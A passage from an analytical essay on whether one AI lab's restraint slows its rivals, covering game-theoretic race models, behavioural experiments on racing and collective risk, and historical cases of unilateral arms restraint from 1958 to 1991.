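The rivals' response in Gan's baseline is less robust than the direct effect because it depends on the size of the prize. When one lab drops back, the others become more likely to win. With three or more evenly matched labs, this moves each remaining lab's chance of winning closer to one half, where a small lead makes the most difference, so they have a reason to speed up. But they can also expect to be worth more if everyone survives, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe and therefore a reason to slow down.

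When one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down too. The threshold rises to 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five, so with five labs the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 15 times the rest of a lab's business. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly 3*B*, so a small amount of restraint by one lab has no effect on the others.

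If one of three labs almost drops out of the contest, the formula implies that the other two slow down when the prize is worth more than *B* and speed up when it is worth less. Speeding up cancels part of the direct benefit of the first lab's restraint. If the prize is worth between *B* and 3*B*, rivals speed up in response to slight restraint but slow down in response to drastic restraint.

It's hard to say which of these cases is closest to the AI industry. Gan assumes the size of the prize, and we can't infer it from the speed of the race, because a small prize in a very sensitive contest produces the same speed as a large prize in a less sensitive one.

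Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about how rivals respond. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so going slower leaves more for safety. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. This can leave every firm better off, including the one that committed, as in the two-team example above. In Gan's model, the restrained lab is worse off. One difference is that Gan's lab gives its spare compute to customers instead of using it for extra safety research.

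In both models, risk rises with the number of competitors. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each additional lab has its own compute, and the risk is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, every firm keeps racing even though it expects the technology to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". That reasoning holds for a selfish firm but is much weaker for anyone who cares about the total risk, because each firm that joins the race makes the catastrophe more likely for everybody.

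### More safety research, or more openness

A company that doesn't want to fall behind might prefer to keep its speed and spend more on safety. Gan tests this for the whole industry by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent without limiting speed. The risk falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent, a slightly larger drop than one lab achieves by nearly halting its research. It would have fallen to about 46 per cent if the labs had kept their research shares at 50 per cent, but they raise them to 75 per cent because safer development makes speed less dangerous. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, so Gan expects the race to continue.

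The labs in this test spend all their compute on research and safety, leaving none for customers. Real companies need revenue to pay for their chips, so they probably couldn't speed up this much. The true benefit of safety spending may therefore be somewhat larger than Gan's figure.

Gan also finds that open source could slow the labs to the same pace as a common rule. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help any of them win the prize. The labs would also share a single frontier, so a lab that advanced it would make everyone's AI more dangerous, including its own. Each lab would then weigh the whole hazard against what it would lose by delaying, as the three would if they decided together.

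This result depends on publication being complete and immediate. If findings come out after a few months, the lab that made them has a head start for that long. If labs keep some research private, they again gain from moving fast. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings too. Publishing everything would also help people who want to cause harm. And one company can't create these conditions alone. If it published its findings while its rivals kept theirs secret, it would help them race.

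### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan describes the baseline as a scenario, not an estimate. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 per cent risk come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which offered the numbers only "for the sake of example". Gan then chose κ so that the companies would put 50 per cent of their compute into research. The model can therefore show how strong the competition for a commercial prize would have to be to explain a race of that speed, if the other assumptions are right, but it can't show that AI companies race because of such a prize.

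*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the assumed split of compute with Anthropic's figures for 2026. Safety took about 6 per cent of the company's research compute in one week, and paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 per cent of its spending on compute, compared with the assumed 45 per cent. But changing the starting research share and refitting the model does not change the results for racing labs.

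The level of risk matters more. Gan also works through a version in which racing carries a 25 per cent risk, the probability that a group of forecasters gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The racing hurdle is then 1.7 per cent a month, about 7 times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. A common rule lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 per cent. If one lab adopted the common-rule share and its rivals didn't respond, the risk would fall to about 18.5 per cent. This fall is smaller than in the baseline, but it is 31 per cent of the common rule's reduction, compared with 20 per cent for the direct effect in the baseline. At lower levels of risk, the labs' risks overlap less, so a lab that stops removes close to its full third of the total.

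Gan's most important assumption is probably that each lab has its own separate hazard, which lets one lab remove a third of the danger by itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead makes the risk depend only on the most advanced firm. If that is correct, one of three equally advanced labs can stop without directly changing the risk. Even if the other two cut their research to 35 per cent, as in Gan's baseline, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 71 per cent. Restraint would also achieve less if the labs shared a cause of failure, such as a flawed training method.

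Treating each lab's hazard as separate may also make restraint look less useful than it is. In Gan's model, each lab learns about safety only from its own work. But a company that slowed down could put the compute it saved into safety research, which its rivals could copy. However, the model also leaves out displacement, such as engineers moving from the restrained lab to its rivals, which could make restraint less useful.

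The last major simplification is that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. Three quarters of the baseline hazard falls in roughly the last three months of an 18-month race, which suggests slowing down near the end. The AI Futures Project argues for this, partly because the more capable AI systems available by then could help with safety research. But in Gan's companion study of a single lab, where the research share can change over time, the deepest cuts often come at the start, because an early delay lets safety knowledge build up before every later stage. The disagreement is largely about whether a month of safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, and Gan's baseline assumes that it doesn't.

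Fixed shares also prevent the labs from reacting to one another as the race goes on. A lab can't slow down for a month to see whether its rivals follow, or threaten to speed up again if they don't.

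## When do rivals answer restraint with restraint?

Real companies can slow down for a while, watch their rivals and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh published a model of this in September 2026, a game in which two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to what the other has done.

### Racing and pacing

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can keep safe, rises at a constant rate *g*. If *g* is 1/2, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

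The firms face no hazard while the more advanced one is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard usually grows with the distance, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which here means staying at the threshold as it advances at speed *g*. If they are already above it, pausing doesn't make them safe until the threshold catches up.

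Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profits at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Speed at which the safety threshold rises | 1/2 |
| α | Rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability | 2 |
| β | Rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows | 1 |
| *r* | Discount rate | 3 |
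| λ | Effective hazard: the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the real, changing hazard | 0.9 |

Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one of them slows to the speed of safety while the other races, the slower firm's profit growth falls by more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with these two numbers:

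- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with each other on the threshold can't sustain pacing. The danger is too small for them to give up the growth.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing isn't. The danger is so great that a leader on the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

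These two firms find it easier to restrain themselves with a more dangerous technology because they know the hazard exactly and a disaster ruins them both. But they count only their own profits, so even a hazard in the lowest range may be far too high for everyone else.

### The same slowdown can succeed or fail

With the example's values, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so an effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. For two firms level on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 0.400 times their current rate of profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ), or 0.345. Both would therefore prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about alone.

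Suppose one firm is on the threshold and the other is slightly behind. The leader slows to the speed of safety, and the follower keeps racing until it draws level. If the follower still keeps racing, the leader has to race too. The leader has then had a short period of safety but lost its lead, and ends up with 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. If the follower paces once it has caught up, the model's formulas give the leader 0.3699.

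| What the follower does after catching up | Leader's payoff if it slows down | Leader's payoff if it races from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Races on | 0.3396 | 0.3448 |
| Paces too | 0.3699 | 0.3448 |

The leader slows down in both rows. It gains 7 per cent if the follower paces and loses 1.5 per cent if the follower doesn't, so whether it should slow down depends on what it expects the follower to do. With these numbers, slowing down is worth it if the leader thinks there is more than about a 17 per cent chance that the follower will pace.

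In both cases, the follower races until it catches up. A company that slows down and sees its rival press on therefore can't yet conclude that its restraint has failed. It can find out only once the two are level, and by then it has given up its lead.

Restraint also has to come early enough. If the firms are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of risk without growth, so they keep racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing.

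Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, raising *g* from 1/2 to 3/4 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing stops being an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger, however close *g* comes to the speed of a racing firm.

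### The threat of renewed racing

Firms can also base their choices on what happened earlier. Suppose both use a grim trigger, a strategy of pacing until either firm breaks away and then racing forever. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, breaking away starts a race worth 0.345, while continued pacing is worth 0.400, so each firm does better to keep pacing.

A threat like this works only if the other firm would carry it out. Fudenberg and Koh show that it would if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. Under that condition, the threat can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together.

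A promise to pace *whatever the rival does* can therefore be worse than a conditional one. If a firm in the example kept such a promise, its rival would race, because racing without ever facing a response would be worth 0.417 to the rival, compared with 0.400 for pacing. In the two-team race of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, an unconditional commitment to safety made the other team safer too.

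The drawback of this threat is that carrying it out means starting the dangerous race. Under a grim trigger, restraint never resumes once it ends, so a false alarm about a rival's progress would be as destructive as real cheating.

### When a rival's progress stays hidden

AI companies often have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the game by assuming that a rival sees a new model only after a fixed lag, when its developer deploys it. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival responds. The rival can't catch up, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

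The table uses their formula with a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged. Pacing is worth 0.400 whatever the lag.

| Lag before the rival sees new models | Value of secretly breaking away |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

Pacing collapses once the lag exceeds about 0.61 units of time. We can't convert this into months, because the growth rates in the example are arbitrary. At that lag, a cheat's lead would eventually raise its profits about 84 per cent above what pacing would have brought.

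A long lag matters most when the effective hazard is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Above that range, pacing is possible with any lag, and below it, pacing is impossible even with a very short one.

Firms may therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before they deploy it, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. A company can do this on its own, and doing so removes its temptation to cheat, which makes its promise to pace itself easier to believe. But it would still need a way to see what its rival is doing.

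### How much trust is enough?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh begin with this exchange and ask what makes such an agreement hard. In their model, a firm that stops developing its technology can't start again.

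If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where a firm without an active rival would stop. A firm that reaches this point knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too.

If rivals are slow to learn that a firm has stopped, that firm falls behind while the danger continues, and racing forever can become an equilibrium. In the paper's numerical example, this happens only if the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, although a race ends in disaster after an average of one unit. The threshold is this high because the firms are patient. They value a safe future at 10 times their current rate of profit and an endless race at only about 1.2 times, so stopping is worthwhile even if the news has only a small chance of arriving before a disaster.

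Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a firm that would never stop. If news is instant and the numbers are the same as before, stopping first is worth it when there is at least about a 5 per cent chance that the rival is willing to follow. This figure, like the 17 per cent in the other model, depends on numbers chosen for illustration. Still, both examples show that a firm may have good reason to stop first even if it thinks its rival will probably not follow.

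Faster news doesn't always help. It makes it more rewarding to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But if the firms have agreed to stop on the same day, faster news also makes it cheaper to break the agreement, race on and wait for proof that the other has stopped. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, the example works out as follows:

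- If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can keep an agreement to stop together immediately, though racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, each prefers to wait for proof, and both race until disaster.
- If it takes less than about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse when trust is low, though a large one would make them better.

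### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

A firm or state that can see whether its rival is holding back will usually also learn how capable the rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how this knowledge affects two states building a dangerous military technology. Its model adds luck to an earlier one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which public knowledge of capabilities could make a two-team race more dangerous. With luck added, a lead improves a state's chances of winning but doesn't guarantee a win.

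Public knowledge of states' capabilities has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the weaker has little hope of catching up and the stronger has little to fear, but states that learn they are nearly level cut corners on safety, because a small advantage could decide the race. The second effect is larger only if small leads matter a lot. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge is riskier than secrecy only when a lead equal to a tenth of the range between no safety and complete safety gives a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning. When luck matters more, openness is safer. States take the fewest risks when they don't know their own capability, since they can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

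In a variant of the model, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. Each state then chooses less safety, because its rival gets part of the benefit. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, safety is 45 per cent lower than when only the winner's technology can cause one. That figure is for the version where states don't know their own capabilities.

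The states in this model choose their safety level once, so they can't use what they learn to reward or punish each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, information helps because rivals can do this. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that openness is most useful when rivals can respond to what they see, and most dangerous when they are nearly level and can't make their restraint depend on each other's.

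Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with historical races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. On their reading, he hoped that the United States would give up a race it seemed to have lost. But he offered no proof, and the Americans, believing they were behind, started building missiles rapidly. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

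This fits the idea that a state takes more risks when it believes it is weak. The later build-up fits less well, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. There is also only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, and the cases illustrate the theory rather than test it.

### People in a simulated race

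All these models assume that firms or states work out their best strategy and follow it. Experiments can test whether people behave at all like this. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338.

Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points,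 worth £2. If the players were level, they split it.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90.

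Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The payoffs may explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize and, even with the 90 per cent maximum, carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Choosing Unsafe once would have earned about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

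The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, after seeing how people had behaved in the first two, and it drew a different mix of participants: 69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. So the higher rate of Unsafe choices in the 10 per cent version may not be entirely due to the lower risk.

The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This is both worrying and encouraging for restraint, because people were also more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so. But part of the pattern may arise because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In a second analysis that allowed for such lasting differences, the association was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

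The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, participants who were further behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.048). It wasn't significant in the same analysis without each participant's first choice. In a simpler analysis, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as proof of causation.

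### Avoiding a shared disaster

In that experiment, a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. Manfred Milinski and colleagues instead had students face a loss together in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Thirty groups of six students played, and each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds, students could put €0, €2 or €4 into their group's common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, the whole group lost its remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

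Students who contributed a fair share would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody contributed, they would keep an average of €4 when the risk of losing everything was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. So the groups had a strong reason to reach the target only at 90 per cent. Even then, only five of the ten groups succeeded, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

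Unlike real negotiators, the students in the previous study couldn't discuss what to do. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play in 40 groups of ten, and let each student propose a non-binding target for the group and make a non-binding pledge to contribute. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip gave each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

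When the students knew they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. In another version, they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all ten groups failed, and so did ten more that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss.

The students' incentives explain this difference well. If nine students have bought 15 chips each and the threshold is 150, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by spending €6, so each student wants to contribute as long as the others keep their word. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. Including the €0.05 that every chip pays each student, this is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the whole group. Once a student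 has used up the cheap chips, the next one costs €1, so buying it helps the group but loses the buyer money, which turns the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

The students also broke their pledges more often when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, one person bought far fewer chips than pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, students pledged slightly more, almost 16 chips on average, but bought fewer than 8, and 82 per cent fell short of their pledge.

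Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above that level, and their experiment strongly supported the prediction. Research that only narrows down where a danger begins could therefore be enough to make cooperation possible. According to the review of earlier experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people also cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

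These findings raise a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's September model, in which firms always know exactly where the safety threshold is. AI companies don't know at what level of capability their systems would become dangerous, and if they disagree about it, each can claim to be pacing while its rivals think it is racing. But the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment contributed only once, so they couldn't respond to anyone who broke a pledge. Companies that deal with each other for years may be able to keep up restraint under more uncertainty than the students could.

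### Leading by example

The experiments closest to unilateral caution let one person act first. In *Leading by Example with and without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Güth et al., 2007), one member of some groups contributed to a public good before the others decided. Groups with such a leader contributed more than groups in which everyone chose at the same time, and more still if the leader could exclude members. When groups could choose whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one, although groups with leaders did much better.

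Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden's *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (2003) studied an activity that benefits the person who does it but harms everyone, as greenhouse gas emissions do. When a leader set a good example, the others did on average 13 per cent less of the harmful activity than people in groups without a leader. A leader with no power over others can therefore still influence them to hold back by example, though the effect in this experiment was modest.

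Some people don't respond at all. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a collective-risk experiment in which groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects, but communication had no effect on the real free riders. Such free riders matter much more under a weakest-link rule, where the lowest individual effort decides the outcome, than where the group's total effort does.

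### From students to companies and states

The stakes in these experiments were small. Participants in the simulated AI race earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. They played as individuals, anonymously and against strangers, whereas the head of a company answers to investors and a board, and a government can retaliate against a rival for decades. The 13 per cent is therefore not a forecast of how much other AI companies would slow down if one of them did.

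Experiments are better at showing whether changing one condition changes behaviour. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups played under the same rules and differed only in what they knew about the threshold and the loss. Groups that knew the threshold succeeded 18 times out of 20, while those that didn't know it always failed. An effect this large is unlikely to depend on the particular students. The students also had advantages that countries lack, since they were equally rich, knew the odds and agreed on what counted as a disaster. If they still failed when the threshold was uncertain, that uncertainty is probably a serious obstacle for governments too, though governments can use trade restrictions and other penalties that the students didn't have.

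It is harder to say whether companies would be more or less cooperative than the people in the experiments. When only the threshold was uncertain, 36 per cent of the students bought exactly ten chips, although buying none would have left them better off. They may have done so out of fairness, and a company that gave up profits for this reason might lose its investors. But companies can sign contracts, inspect each other's work and build a reputation over many years, and a real catastrophe would cost their owners and employees far more than €15.

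## What followed when states gave up a weapon or a test first?

Governments have sometimes given up a weapon or a kind of test before their rivals agreed to do the same. In four well-documented cases from 1958 to 2022, the records show what the first mover gave up and how its rivals responded, but it is harder to establish what would have happened otherwise.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

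On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and appealed to the United States and Britain to do the same. It gave up little at first, because it had finished its largest series of tests so far only days earlier. The United States was about to begin a large series of its own.

The Americans went ahead with their tests, but the Soviet announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. President Eisenhower and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to hold a conference of scientists on how to detect tests. It met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a detection system was feasible. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations on a ban began.

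Both sides then hurried to test before the talks opened. The Soviet Union resumed testing after a six-month halt and carried out its last tests in early November, a few days after the talks had started. From then until September 1961, none of the three powers tested, although they had signed no agreement.

Time reported in 1959 that the moratorium seriously hindered American research on compact weapons with less fallout. Eisenhower extended it by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the warheads, then let the formal promise lapse at the end of that year. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he declared the country free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The United States still did not resume testing for another 20 months.

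Each side could easily detect the other's explosions in the air, but a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted inspections on Soviet territory. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union feared inspectors would find out how far it had exaggerated its nuclear strength. Khrushchev's boast about turning out missiles like sausages was also an obstacle to a test ban. In February 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States proposed a treaty that would first ban tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviet Union refused.

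At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. Two months later it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, of about 50 megatons. The United States held an underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but didn't start a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. The Soviet Union tested openly but had prepared in secret for months, which gave it a head start, as hidden progress does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

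CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of attempts at nuclear cooperation between the great powers, classes the moratorium as a partial success and then a failure. The test counts fit this assessment. By the usual counts, there were 55 tests worldwide in 1957 and 116 in 1958, then none in 1959, 3 in 1960, 71 in 1961 and 178 in 1962. France, which had not joined the moratorium, carried out all three of the 1960 tests. The average for 1959 to 1962 was 63 a year, higher than the 1957 figure. Testing was already increasing before the moratorium, so the total might have been higher without it, but many tests were probably only postponed.

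The new tests spread fallout, and according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, public alarm about it finally forced the governments to negotiate a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty left out underground tests because the three still couldn't agree on inspections, and they all kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

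The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 might have come without the testing moratorium, since people were already alarmed about fallout before either one. But the Soviet halt to testing in 1958 led to the first joint study of how to detect tests, and the treaty banned the kinds of test that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

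By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an American complex with a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site at Dugway in Utah and a production plant. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, whether or not other states did, and in February 1970 he added toxins (poisons made by living things). Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but kept its research on defences.

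Nixon's stated reason was that the effects of biological weapons were massive, unpredictable and perhaps impossible to control. The timing is still surprising because, as *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology points out, the programme had just begun to produce effective weapons after 25 years of work. Historians usually add that the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons would have added little to its power, but they could have given much poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. On this view, the United States gained from discouraging every country, including itself, from developing them.

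Britain, which had given up its own offensive programme in the 1950s, had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The treaty does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

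The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

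A weapons plant can look very much like a vaccine factory, which made secrecy easy and the American renunciation hard to believe. Nixon had kept his word but could not prove it to people who expected him to lie. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were merely hiding their programme better.

The American decision probably did not cause the Soviet expansion. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and Soviet officials who believed that the Americans were still making biological weapons had no reason to expect a monopoly. The United States could also still use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Ending production removed the risk of an accident at home like the one at Sverdlovsk, regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

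### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

In September 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up. Hardliners had attempted a coup in August, and thousands of short-range nuclear weapons were spread across republics that were about to become independent. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert.

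In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch (2018) calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act on its own but challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Koch explains that only the proposals for further talks and for a new treaty on long-range weapons required a Soviet response.

Both sides moved fast. The morning after Bush's speech, crews at 11 air bases taxied their bombers away from the alert areas (Koch 2012). By that evening no American bomber was on alert, for the first time in over 30 years. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet withdrawals on 5 October, eight days after the speech. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin responded the next day. Between 1990 and 1994 the American stockpile fell from about 21,000 warheads to 11,000, although the end of the Cold War would have led to some of these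 reductions anyway.

The United States gave up little that it still needed. Its nuclear artillery in West Germany was meant to stop an invasion through East Germany, which no longer existed, and Bush might well have withdrawn it within a few years anyway. But the first treaty to reduce long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union would last only three more months. By acting first, Bush gave Gorbachev a reason to start collecting his weapons while one government still controlled them.

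Moving this fast meant that neither side could inspect the other's work. Satellites can show whether bombers stand ready on a runway, but not how many warheads are in a storage bunker. American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises, and by outside estimates it still has more than a thousand short-range warheads. No treaty has ever limited such warheads. Bush's proposed treaty on long-range weapons became START II, which both presidents signed in 1993 but which never took effect.

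The exchange resembles a method that the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) for escaping the arms race. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT:

1. One side publicly announces a small concession in advance, says that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other to respond in some way.
2. It carries out the concession on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing, and makes it easy to check.
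3. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession is larger. If the other side tries to exploit the concession, the first resists just enough to deny it any gain, and later tries again.
4. Throughout, the first side keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack.

Because the response to exploitation is measured, a false alarm would do less damage than under a grim trigger.

Bush's initiative was public, invited a response without waiting for one, and left the American deterrent intact. But it was hardly graduated, since the largest step came first. Moscow heard of it only hours before the speech, and many of the withdrawals were hard to check. Osgood had recommended small, visible steps because he was writing about two governments that deeply distrusted each other. By 1991 Bush and Gorbachev had been cooperating for years, so their success is weak evidence about whether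 Osgood's method works between enemies. Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 was closer to what Osgood had in mind, since it was modest, public and easy to check, and came only eight months after the two countries had nearly gone to war.

### The pledge not to destroy satellites

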